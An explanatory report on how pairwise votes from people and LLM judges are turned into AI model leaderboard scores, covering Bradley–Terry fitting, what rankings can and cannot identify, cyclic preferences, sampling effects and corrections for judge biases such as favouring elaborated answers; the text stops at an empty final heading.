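# Identifying a target human preference from pairwise judgements in model evaluation

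## From pairwise votes to a claim about human preference

Pairwise evaluation ranks AI models by asking a judge which of two answers to the same request is better. The judge may be a person (a rater) or a language model (an LLM judge). A statistical procedure then converts the votes, often millions of them, into one score per model and ranks the models by score. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) points out that buyers use these public leaderboards to choose models and that developers train models on the same sort of judgement. Both groups treat the ranking as a statement of what people prefer.

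*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Zermelo, who wrote of "playing strengths" in 1929, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Its best-known use in AI is Arena, a public website that the research organisation LMSYS opened as Chatbot Arena in April 2023. The site later became a company, for a time under the name LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users on some 50 models in January 2024. By 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026).

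### From one vote to a rank

When a visitor to Arena asks for, say, a three-day itinerary in Lisbon, the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". Arena instructs visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs" (*How It Works*). The models' names appear only after the vote, and any vote cast once they are visible doesn't affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores out of ten because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply the same grading rubric, and people can pick the better of two answers without one.

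A single visit yields very little: one person, on one request, liked one answer better. The rest comes from pooling, and the usual tool for pooling is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model one score, *s*, and makes the vote probability (the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers A to B) depend on the gap between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning a vote. If A's score is 0.5 higher, its chance is 1/(1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 1/1.607, or about 62%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

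The formula uses only the difference between two models' scores, so a single score carries no information on its own. Scores of 1.5 and 1.0 predict a 62% vote probability, and so do scores of 101.5 and 101.0. No number of votes could distinguish these two scales, so statisticians fix one model's score at zero or make all the scores sum to zero.

Fitting uses the formula to work out scores from votes. Say A won 62 of 100 votes against B, and B won 62 of 100 against C. Scores of about 1.0, 0.5 and 0 reproduce both results, and they also imply that A would win 73 votes in 100 against C, even if nobody ever compared the two. With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, and the formula describes all of them with 426 free numbers, on the assumption that real votes are this consistent. In practice the scores are fitted by logistic regression, which finds the scores that make the votes actually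 cast most probable (LMSYS, 2024). Until December 2023 the site used Elo ratings, which come from chess, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that standard Elo assumes a player's performance changes over time.

Some pairs come up far more often than others. The early site favoured pairs on which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with extra appearances for new and leading ones. The comparison distribution is how often each pair is judged, and Arena tries to cancel its effect by reweighting. If A meets B 900 times and C 100 times, the raw votes give A's results against B nine times as much influence on its score as its results against C. Dividing each vote by its pair's share of the total (0.9 or 0.1) gives the two pairs equal weight. However,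 each A–C vote then counts as much as nine A–B votes, so chance variation in those 100 votes has more effect on the score. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records wider confidence intervals and more ties after the company strengthened its reweighting in July 2025.

The published numbers look like chess ratings because Arena multiplies the fitted scores by 400 and adds 1,000. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call this step purely cosmetic in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. Chess ratings use powers of ten where the formula above uses powers of e. On the chess scale, a 200-point lead means a win probability of about 76%, according to notes from the University at Buffalo, and the 0.5 gap in the example is about 87 points. The top scores in the November 2026 table are very close. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon, which means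 it would win 51 votes in 100 against Argon. The model in fifteenth place, 34 points behind the leader, would still win about 45 votes in 100 against it.

Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. It ranks models by score and prints beside each rank a "rank spread", the best and worst positions that the models' confidence intervals allow.

### What the score is an estimate of

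Statisticians distinguish between the estimand, the estimator and the estimate. The estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to measure, such as the average height of the adults in a town. The estimator is the procedure used to estimate it, such as taking the mean height of 200 adults drawn at random. The estimate is the result, perhaps 171 cm. An estimate can be inaccurate because of bad luck or a bad procedure. It can also be accurate but measure the wrong quantity, for example if the reader wanted to know the average height of children.

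Chiang and colleagues are explicit about all three. Their estimand is the set of Bradley–Terry scores that would best fit an unlimited supply of Arena votes in which every pair of models is equally common. Their estimator is the reweighted regression, and the 1,527 points of Gemini 4 Carbon are an estimate. Arena's votes come from whoever visits, on whatever they ask, so more votes bring the estimate closer to that estimand but not to a different quantity, such as the preference of everybody who uses a chatbot at work.

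Before considering sample size, we need to know whether the votes can identify the preference we want to measure. A quantity is *identified* when unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would fix it to one value. Suppose two children stand on a bathroom scale together and it shows 60 kg. Their total weight is identified, but their separate weights are not, because repeating the weighing would never distinguish 30 kg and 30 kg from 35 kg and 25 kg. Weighing one child alone would identify both weights. Assuming that the children weigh the same would too, but the answer would only be as good as the assumption. Similarly, if the Bradley–Terry formula holds and some chain of comparisons links all the models, votes identify the differences between scores but not their overall level. That failure is harmless because nobody needs the level, but other identification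 failures are not, and even nine million votes cannot fix them.

### What "people prefer A" leaves open

Turning a fitted score into the sentence "people prefer A" takes at least five decisions, and the sentence shows none of them.

Anyone can vote on Arena as often as they like, so someone who votes fifty times has fifty times the influence of someone who votes once. Chiang and colleagues expected its users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers.

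A model's win rate also depends on the mix of prompts. To see how much topic matters, Chiang and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to judge GPT-4 against the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts per topic. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations. Its overall win rate would be 75% with equal numbers of both, but under 58% with nine film requests for every programming request, even though the models and judgements were the same. Arena's mix of prompts also changes over time. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into battles, and it noted that these lean towards longer queries, harder prompts and coding.

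The choice of pairs matters for a similar reason. If a model wins 90% of its votes against weak opponents and 45% against strong ones, its overall win rate depends on how often it meets each. Weighting all pairs equally is a reasonable choice, but adding a dozen weak models to the list would still raise the model's win rate.

The wording of the question may matter more than it seems to. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change during that time. In the fourteen pairs that appeared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. The same voters grew harsher over time. Yet among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. People's answers to "is either of these good enough?" changed over the months while their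 answers to "which is better?" did not, so a ranking built on the second question would not have shown the change.

The last step is to summarise the votes. This can be done, for example, with Bradley–Terry scores or with each model's win rate, also called its Borda score, which is its average vote probability against all the other models. Neither accounts for how strongly people prefer one model to another. Suppose 62 of 100 people each get 1 unit more benefit from A than from B, while the other 38 each get 3 units more from B. A wins the vote, but B's average utility (the mean benefit per person) is higher by (38 × 3 − 62 × 1) / 100 = 0.52 units. Anyone who says that people prefer A is ranking the models by votes rather than by average utility, usually without noticing the choice.

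### Two readings of a judge

Even with all five decisions made, a vote probability of 62% can arise in very different ways. Perhaps A is somewhat better, but every rater perceives this imperfectly and would pick A about 62 times in 100. Or perhaps 62% of raters would always pick A and the other 38% would always pick B. If each person votes once, the tallies look the same in both cases.

What may be called the instrument reading treats judges as imperfect measures of a single preference, so when they disagree, some of them are wrong. The population reading treats their differences as part of what the study is trying to measure. Averaging their votes then describes how preferences are divided in the population, and there is no single correct preference behind the average.

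Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, object that Arena's scoring assumes a generic, average person behind every vote, even though some users want concision and others thoroughness, and some want safety and others creativity. The objection applies to anyone who treats the score as a model's one true quality. It is weaker against the procedure itself, because Chiang and colleagues define their target as the scores that best fit whatever votes arrive, and that definition makes sense even if the voters never come to agree.

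Real votes seem to reflect both differences in preference and factual errors. Chiang and colleagues took 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models and had experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley, judge them again. The experts worked blind and spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. The crowd agreed with individual experts on 73% to 83% of the battles. The two experts agreed with each other on 90% when the opponent was Llama-2-13b and on 79% when it was GPT-3.5-Turbo. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts that have no correct answer, and most of the remaining gap between crowd and experts to factual errors that the crowd had missed. This explanation is plausible but can't be confirmed from the agreement rates alone. On the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, the crowd agreed with one of the experts more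 often (83%) than the experts agreed with each other (79%).

The two readings also differ on what it means to filter out unreliable voters. Chiang and colleagues proposed catching careless or malicious users by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs and flagging anyone whose record is too improbable. If judges are instruments, this removes faulty ones, but if they are members of a population, it may also remove people who consistently like what most others do not.

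If we treat judges as measuring instruments, the hope for a "judge-independent" preference is that any competent panel would arrive at the same value, given enough votes and a correction for known biases. One such bias is the tendency to favour the left-hand answer, which Arena found in its converted chats.

If the target is a population's preference, the result cannot be fully independent of who the voters are. Suppose 70% of programmers prefer A and 70% of writers prefer B. In a population with seven programmers to every three writers, A gets 58% of the votes. If the proportions are swapped, A gets 42%. Each figure is correct for its population. Independence can only mean that, once somebody has named the target population, the answer should not depend on which of its members happened to vote. An LLM judge belongs to no human population, so it could contribute only a prediction of how the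 members would have voted.

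## What pairwise votes can and cannot determine

Even unlimited votes from every member of a target population would determine only the probability that a vote favors one option over the other in each pair those people compared. Turning these probabilities into a single ranking requires choosing how to combine them, and different reasonable choices can put different models first.

### The preference information in a set of votes

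Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with the raw records and not with a theory of how people vote. Each record holds a prompt, the answer that won and the answer that lost. From the records they define the *conditional preference distribution*. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′, it gives the probability that y wins when the two meet:

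ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)]

Here P(x, y, y′) is the share of all records in which the prompt is x, y wins and y′ loses. Suppose one Lisbon itinerary beats another in 6% of records and loses to it in 2%. Its vote probability is 6/(6 + 2), or 75%. The 8% total is just how often the pair came up, which is part of the comparison distribution. If the site showed the pair half as often, the shares would fall to 3% and 1%, but the vote probability would still be 75%. If the site never showed the pair, the formula would give 0/0, which is undefined. The same definition works when y and y′ are whole models instead of single answers.

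### When one score per model is enough

Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a conditional preference distribution only if the odds have a particular structure. Pukdee and colleagues prove that there must be a positive number h for each answer such that, for every pair that voters compared,

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

The score is then the logarithm of h, so odds must multiply along a chain. If voters prefer A to B by 2 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. If they prefer A to C by 4 to 1 instead, no set of scores reproduces all three results, because the formula has fewer free numbers than there are pairs. With three models, it has two free numbers to fit three pairs.

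Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of producing data that always meets the condition: for each prompt, draw the winning answer from one pool and the losing answer independently from another. Developers do roughly this when they build training data with one good and one bad text generator. If they instead make each winner by editing the loser, the two answers are not independent and the formula may fit badly. Leaderboard voters pick the winner after seeing the pair, so the condition is not guaranteed and the odds themselves need checking.

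### A population with no single order

Suppose that 40% of people rank three models A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 30% rank them C, A, B. Each person judges carefully and consistently, yet A beats B with 70% of the vote, B beats C with 70%, and C beats A with 60%. For every model, a majority prefers one of the others.

The ratio condition fails badly here. The odds of A over B and of B over C are both 7 to 3, so Bradley–Terry scores that match them must give A odds of 49 to 9 over C. That is a win rate of 84%, while the true rate is 40%.

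Fitting still returns scores when the formula is false, and Pukdee and colleagues prove what those scores are. Their theorem uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly a predicted probability q describes a true probability p:

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The expected extra log loss from predicting q when the true probability is p is zero when q equals p, and it grows quickly when a prediction is both confident and wrong. It is about 0.06 nats for a prediction of 53% when the truth is 70%, and about 0.5 nats for a prediction of 84% when the truth is 40%.

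The regression minimizes the average penalty over all votes, where each vote's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores gave to the actual result. For any one pair, the average penalty is the entropy of the votes, which does not depend on the scores, plus the KL divergence between the true and predicted vote probabilities. The regression therefore finds the scores with the smallest average KL divergence, weighting each pair by its share of the comparison distribution. The result is called a *projection* because it is the closest Bradley–Terry can get to the true vote probabilities under this weighted average.

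In the example, changing the mix of pairs alone changes the winner. The table gives the scores that unlimited votes from the same people would produce, with each set adding up to zero.

| Share of votes on A–B, B–C, C–A | Scores of A, B, C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.85, 0, −0.85 | A, B, C |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | −0.55, 0.70, −0.15 | B, C, A |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 0.15, −0.70, 0.55 | C, A, B |
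| 10%, 45%, 45% | −0.23, 0.37, −0.14 | B, C, A |
| equal thirds | 0.13, 0, −0.13 | A, B, C |

When the data contain only A–B and B–C votes, the scores fit both pairs perfectly, and the badly wrong prediction for A against C does not affect the fit. When all three pairs are equally common, those same scores have an average KL divergence of 0.17. The best fit is then a much flatter set of scores, with an average of 0.06, which predicts 53% for A over B, 53% for B over C and 57% for A over C. None of these predictions is close to the truth. The fourth row matters most in practice because it shows that a shortage of A–B votes is enough to put B first, even when every pair gets some votes.

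The raters and their preferences are the same in every row, but the estimand differs, so a larger sample would only make each ranking more certain. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that if the Bradley–Terry model is false and nobody corrects for unequal sampling, different sampling policies can produce different rankings from the same preferences, even with unlimited data.

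Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result on two sets of simulated preferences with the same projection, one that obeyed Bradley–Terry and one that violated it. They fitted scores to between 128 and 131,072 comparisons. On the set that violated Bradley–Terry, the error in the scores, measured against the projection, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 as the number of comparisons grew, but the average error in the predicted vote probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. On the set that obeyed Bradley–Terry, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 points. Scores with narrow confidence intervals can therefore still predict votes poorly.

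Bradley–Terry can score one model above another that beats it head to head, even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose that A beats B with 60% of the vote and C with 80%, while B beats C with 98%. The obvious order is A, B, C. But if a laboratory saves money by comparing A and B only with a common baseline, C, Bradley–Terry gives B a much higher score than A. These preferences violate what Fang and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity, which every Bradley–Terry model satisfies. It requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins.

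### Choosing the score before the method

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, reverse the usual order of work. They first define the score as a function of the vote probabilities, and only then look for a way to estimate it. They call the result a *generalized average ranking score*:

θ = E[F(μ(X))]

Here μ(X) is the full set of vote probabilities on a prompt X, F is the function the analyst chooses to turn them into scores, and E is the average over prompts. The definition does not assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true, and the comparison distribution does not appear in it.

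One choice of F is Frauen and colleagues' version of the Bradley–Terry projection. It finds the scores whose differences are closest to the pairs' log-odds in squared distance, weighting every pair equally. In the cyclic example, A's log-odds are 0.85 against B and −0.41 against C, so its score is a third of their sum, or 0.15. B scores 0 and C scores −0.15. These scores differ slightly from those in the last row of the table, which are based on KL divergence instead of squared distance.

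A gets 70% of the votes against B and 40% against C, so its win rate, the average of the two, is 55%. B gets 30% against A and 70% against C, so its win rate is 50%. C gets 60% against A and 30% against B, so its win rate is 45%.

Rank Centrality, a relative of the PageRank method for ranking web pages, scores each model by the share of time a hypothetical rater would spend on it in the long run while switching between models. The rater moves from the current model to another with a probability proportional to how often the other model beats it. From A, the rater moves to B a third of the time and to C two thirds of the time. The scores are 34.7% for A, 32.9% for C and 32.5% for B. C now ranks above B because it beats A more often, and wins over A count for more because the rater spends the most time there. If the rater instead picks a rival at random and stays put whenever the current model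 wins, the order goes back to A, B, C.

All of these scores would agree on the order if a single set of Bradley–Terry scores explained the votes on every prompt. Otherwise they can disagree even about two models. If A wins 98% of the votes against B on a quarter of prompts and 30% on the rest, its overall vote probability is 47%, so B has the higher win rate. But A's log-odds are 3.89 on the first group of prompts and −0.85 on the second, which averages 0.34 in A's favour across all prompts. Frauen and colleagues' projection therefore puts A first. Arena's regression pools the prompts before fitting, so it would put B first. Both results are called Bradley–Terry scores, but the projection gives much more credit for winning a prompt by a wide margin.

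Win rates have their own weakness, because adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose that, in the cyclic example, C's developer adds a second version of C and voters treat it exactly like the original. A now has two opponents that usually beat it, so its win rate falls to 0.50. B now has two opponents that it usually beats, so its win rate rises to 0.57 and it takes first place, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

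Real rankings may be less sensitive to the choice of score than these examples suggest. Frauen and colleagues computed all three scores for 20 models from Chatbot Arena votes on 32,980 prompts, using an estimator that corrects for errors in predicted votes. All three rankings were broadly similar to an earlier published one, though the Bradley–Terry projection differed from it most. The choice of score probably matters most among models that are already close, which are the ones leaderboard readers tend to compare.

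### Which pairs get votes

A score defined through vote probabilities can't always be identified from the data. To identify it, Frauen and colleagues need two assumptions. *Positivity* means that on every kind of prompt, each pair of models has some chance of receiving a vote. *Missing at random* means that, for a given prompt, whether a vote on a pair enters the data doesn't depend on which way that vote goes.

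Without positivity, some scores are not identified. If nobody in the cyclic example compares C with A, B's win rate is still 0.50, but A's could be anything from 0.35 to 0.85. If A would take more than 30% of the votes against C, the order is A, B, C, and if it would take less, the order is C, B, A. More votes on the other two pairs can't show which order is right. Bradley–Terry fills in 84% for A against C, but it derives that number from its formula, since nobody voted on that pair.

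The missing-at-random assumption can fail even when every pair is shown often. Suppose visitors are evenly split between A and B, but only half of those who prefer B vote, while everyone who prefers A does. Out of 100 visitors, A gets 50 votes and B gets 25, so A appears to be preferred 67% of the time instead of 50%. More visitors with the same voting habits would not correct this estimate. A platform can ensure positivity by pairing models at random, but this doesn't remove the bias, because visitors still choose whether to vote.

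Analysts can also create the problem. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reweights Arena's results so that common pairs don't dominate, but leaves out every "both bad" vote. The reweighting corrects for how often the site showed each pair, but not for the removal of votes because of their content, so the scores apply only when the voter didn't reject both answers. This is reasonable to measure, as long as the scores aren't taken as the view of everyone who voted.

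Sargent and colleagues show that adaptive sampling, in which a platform uses past votes to decide which pair to show next, is harmless under conditions the platform can control. The platform must choose each pair before seeing the new vote, keep every pair's probability of being shown above a fixed minimum, and let its sampling rule stabilize over time. The analyst then divides each vote by the probability the platform gave that pair at that moment.

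If the site chooses which pairs to show based on the prompt, each vote must be divided by the probability of showing its pair on that kind of prompt. Suppose that half of all prompts are about coding, and that A beats B 90% of the time on those and 40% of the time on the rest, so A's true win rate is 65%. If the site shows this pair on 30% of coding prompts and 10% of others, three quarters of the pair's votes come from coding and A appears to win 77.5% of the time. Dividing every vote by the pair's overall share of 20% leaves that figure unchanged, but dividing coding votes by 0.3 and the others by 0.1 gives the correct 65%.

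A platform may also want to stop showing a pair once the result seems clear. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's sampling probability shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimator of its vote probability can keep improving at the usual rate, where four times as many votes halve the error, though slower improvement remains possible. The savings from such adaptive sampling can be small. In simulations by Chiang and colleagues, it cut the votes needed to estimate vote probabilities to a set precision from 6,800 to 4,400, but those needed for Bradley–Terry scores only from 17,200 to 16,400.

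### Is Bradley–Terry a useful summary even when it is false?

Chiang and colleagues never claimed that the formula was exactly true, and they use "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples when it is wrong. They also weight pairs equally, so the sampling policy no longer changes the target, which answers the objection from the table above. Fang and colleagues mention another argument for the formula, which is that among all sets of vote probabilities that give each model the same average result, Bradley–Terry's has the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds as little structure as possible to those averages.

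The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each model's predicted total of wins equal to its actual total. In the cyclic example with equal weights, A's predicted win rates of 53% and 57% add up to 110%, as do its actual rates of 70% and 40%. So when all pairs count equally, Bradley–Terry always ranks models in the same order as their win rates. Anyone who accepts win rates as a summary should therefore accept this ranking too, including its sensitivity to near-copies.

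Data can test whether the scores also describe how people vote on particular pairs. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry to some comparisons and checks whether it predicts the rest worse than the raw results for each pair do. If it does, the paper treats the ranking as a "score-based projection" rather than a true order of preference. In the paper's own data, the fitted scores predicted no worse than the raw results after some comparisons were filtered out, which is reassuring only about the comparisons that were kept.

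Passing this test is weaker evidence than it seems. When each pair has only a few votes, raw results are so noisy that a false formula can beat them. The test also can't detect errors on pairs missing from the data. If the cyclic population compared only A with B and B with C, Bradley–Terry would pass perfectly.

Other tests look for cycles directly. Singh and Davidov (2026) developed several in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* and found substantial cyclic preferences in real data where earlier analyses had missed them. But failing to find a cycle doesn't show that a single order exists, as Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A gets at least half the votes against B, and B against C, then A gets at least half against C. The usual tests treat this as the null hypothesis,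 so a small dataset will nearly always pass.

Toyoda's test presumes the opposite, so the data must rule out a violation. This can take many votes. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 votes to 40. These results are consistent with the order A, B, C, but they don't quite establish it, because the test statistic is 4.03 and the threshold at the 5% level is about 4.23. The test also requires the same number of votes on every pair, which leaderboards don't have. Many leaderboards have too few votes even to separate their top models. Sargent and colleagues report that on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the possible ranks of the top model ran from 1 to 29.

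The defence therefore works for Bradley–Terry as a summary of average results against a stated list of models with stated weights, but not as a head-to-head forecast, which readers may take the formula to be. In the cyclic example, an equally weighted leaderboard puts A at the top and C at the bottom, and the formula predicts that 57% of a company's users would prefer A to C, when 60% would prefer C. A company choosing between the two needs the vote probability for A against C, which direct votes on that pair can identify without any formula.

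## Separating the quality of an answer from the taste of the judge

Direct votes on a pair of answers show how often judges pick each one, but not why. A judge may pick an answer because it is better, or because it is long, confident or neatly formatted. Many analysts try to estimate the judge's taste from the votes and subtract it. This can work only if the judges made the right kind of comparisons, however many votes the analysts collect.

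### Why votes alone cannot remove a judge's taste

The usual correction adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, write the probability that a judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b as

P(a beats b) = σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and θ is an answer's quality. The feature x is 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a plain one, and the bias coefficient c is the bonus the judge gives for elaboration. The last term, κ, is a bonus for whichever answer comes first.

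Ignoring position for now, suppose a plain answer has a quality of 2, an elaborated answer has a quality of 1.5, and the judge has a bias of 1 toward elaboration. The elaborated answer's apparent quality (its quality plus the judge's bias) is 2.5, so it wins 62% of the votes even though it is worse. The votes would be the same if the elaborated answer had a quality of 2.5 and the judge had no bias, or with any other combination of quality and bias that adds up to 2.5.

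| Quality of plain answer | Quality of elaborated answer | Judge's bias | Votes for elaborated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 62% |
| 2 | 3 | −0.5 | 62% |

The same thing happens with any set of answers. Choose any number δ, add δx to the quality of every answer, and subtract δ from the bias coefficient. The gap between two answers becomes

(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b)

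The δ terms cancel, so the vote probabilities stay the same. Votes therefore identify apparent quality, θ + cx, up to the usual additive constant, but not how much of it comes from the answer's quality and how much from the judge's taste.

Adding more answers doesn't help, because each one has its own unknown quality. Suppose the judge also sees a second plain answer of quality 1 and a second elaborated one of quality 0.5. The votes identify a gap of 1 between the two plain answers and the same gap between the two elaborated ones. But changing δ shifts the inferred quality of both elaborated answers by the same amount, so with a bias of this kind the votes identify the ranking within each style but not across styles.

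Xu and colleagues say that none of this would surprise a psychometrician, but they object that people who evaluate AI models report "debiased" scores as if the data had produced them. They checked the result on verdicts from four LLM judges, in 48 combinations of a judge and a pool of answers. For each value of c, they refitted all the qualities and measured how well the model fit the votes. Moving c by up to 1 in either direction changed the log-likelihood by 0.0000 nats in all 48 cases, and the change was still zero with 26 times as many comparisons. The algebra guarantees this outcome, so the test confirms that the problem arises in the models people actually fit but adds no independent evidence.

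Position bias can be separated from quality because the same answer can come first in one comparison and second in the next. Suppose the elaborated answer leads by 0.5 log-odds in apparent quality, and the judge gives whichever answer comes first a bonus of 0.4. The elaborated answer then wins 71% of the time when it comes first (0.5 + 0.4) and 52% when it comes second (0.5 − 0.4). Quality can't explain the difference, since both answers stayed the same. The average of the two log-odds gives the 0.5 gap in apparent quality, and half the difference between them gives the position bonus of 0.4. Showing every pair in both orders therefore corrects for position bias, but not for the judge's taste for elaboration.

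### What a correction without extra data assumes

Software will still print a value for c, because the analyst also supplies a *prior*, a statement of which values are plausible before any votes come in. Xu and colleagues use bell-shaped priors centred on zero for both quality and bias, and they show that the estimate is then

ĉ = λN Cov(φ, x) / (λN Var(x) + 1/τ²)

where φ is apparent quality, N is the number of answers, and λ and τ set how tight the two priors are. The covariance in the numerator measures how far apparent quality and elaboration rise together, and the formula attributes that shared part to bias.

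With a loose prior on bias and a yes-or-no feature, the estimated bias is the average apparent quality of the elaborated answers minus that of the plain ones. In the example with four answers, these averages are 2 and 1.5, so the estimate is 0.5, while the true bias is 1. The correction lowers the elaborated answers to 2 and 1, which gives them the same average as the plain ones, although their true qualities are 1.5 and 0.5. In effect, the correction assumes that elaborated and plain answers are equally good on average. Here the elaborated answers were worse, so it removed only half of the bias. If they had been better, it would have removed some real quality as well.

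Xu and colleagues first tested the correction in a setting where this assumption was true by design. They built pools of 30 short accounts of the Moon, each with six statements drawn from a list of true and false ones, and defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Five accounts in each pool were entirely correct. Half of the accounts, chosen almost independently of quality, also had an authoritative-sounding but empty clause after each statement. Fifteen LLM judges compared pairs of accounts in both orders, and the researchers measured success by recall, the share of the five correct accounts that ranked in the top five.

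The correction raised recall by between 0.20 and 0.32 for five cheap judges that were competent but biased. For example, Llama-3.1-8B went from 0.50 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-chat went from 0.80 to 1.00. Only Llama and Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B had enough pools to be tested individually for significance, and both gains were significant. A simpler method, which fits ordinary scores and then removes the part predicted by length, did equally well on the full data and rests on the same assumption. Taking a majority vote over the two orders, the standard remedy for position bias, left average recall at 0.61.

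Seven of the stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five correct accounts without any correction. DeepSeek-V4-flash got a perfect score even though it had an estimated bias of 0.63 towards elaboration, presumably because a false statement hurt an account more than the empty clauses helped it. On harder material, where the best answers are closer in quality, the same bias could matter. Correcting a judge that doesn't need it can also lower its recall, which fell from 0.93 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a judge that leaned slightly towards plain answers.

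Correcting for elaboration does more damage when elaboration and quality are correlated. In simulations, the benefit of correcting fell steadily as the correlation rose, and correction became harmful at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on the size of the bias and the number of answers. The threshold was 0.22 with a weak bias of 0.5 and 0.60 with a bias of 3.

In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to score higher, and correcting for length reduced recall from 0.52 to 0.43. In Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt, the correction reduced recall from 0.58 to 0.52. An analyst can't check the correlation between length and quality before deciding whether to correct, because calculating it requires knowing the answers' quality, which the votes failed to identify.

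### Paired renderings and anchor labels

If the analyst controls how the answers look, the cleanest remedy is to show the judge two versions of the same content, one plain and one elaborated. Both versions have the same quality, so the vote depends only on the judge's taste and on position. If the judge picks the elaborated version 73% of the time after allowing for position, its bias toward elaboration is 1. In the example above, the elaborated answer's apparent quality of 2.5 includes this bonus of 1, so its real quality is 1.5 and the plain answer is better.

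Xu and colleagues tested paired renderings with four judges. With 8 different contents, moving c by 1 from its best value lowered the log-likelihood by up to 10.8 nats, which makes the observed votes about 49,000 times less probable. With 40 contents, the drop grew to 172.7 nats. It fell to zero when they analysed the same votes as if each rendering had its own quality, because the information about c comes from knowing that two answers share their content.

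The design also assumes that the rendering doesn't change the answer's quality. That assumption is safe for empty clauses, but not for a worked example or a table that makes figures easier to compare. The experiment would still measure how much a table adds to an answer's chance of winning, but it couldn't show that this effect is a bias. The design also assumes that elaboration has the same effect on the judge whatever the content, which may be false if elaboration sways a judge more on less familiar subjects.

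The second remedy checks the uncertain correction before applying it. The analyst collects a few trusted verdicts, called anchor labels, on pairs from the pool, and applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. Xu and colleagues call this a gate. They tested it on 60 pools with five judges, drawing the anchor labels 100 times per pool. With five anchor labels, the gate wrongly allowed the correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions, and with ten or more it never did. Because these decisions came from 60 independent pools, the results show only that the error rate per pool is below about 6%.

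The gate is conservative, so it also rejects many corrections that would have helped. Even with 40 anchors, it allowed only 59% of them, and recall reached 0.76, compared with 0.85 if the correction had always been on in those pools. The 40 labels cost about $0.14 at a strong LLM judge's prices, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons. But one decision can be reused across many pools, as long as elaboration means the same thing in all of them.

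The choice of anchors also determines what counts as quality. If the anchors come from a strong LLM judge, the gate checks whether the correction brings the cheap judge closer to the strong one, including the strong judge's own tastes. If they are human labels, it checks whether the correction brings the cheap judge closer to the preferences of the people who gave them. With enough human labels, an analyst can estimate how large the correction should be instead of only switching it on or off.

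### Style control on leaderboards

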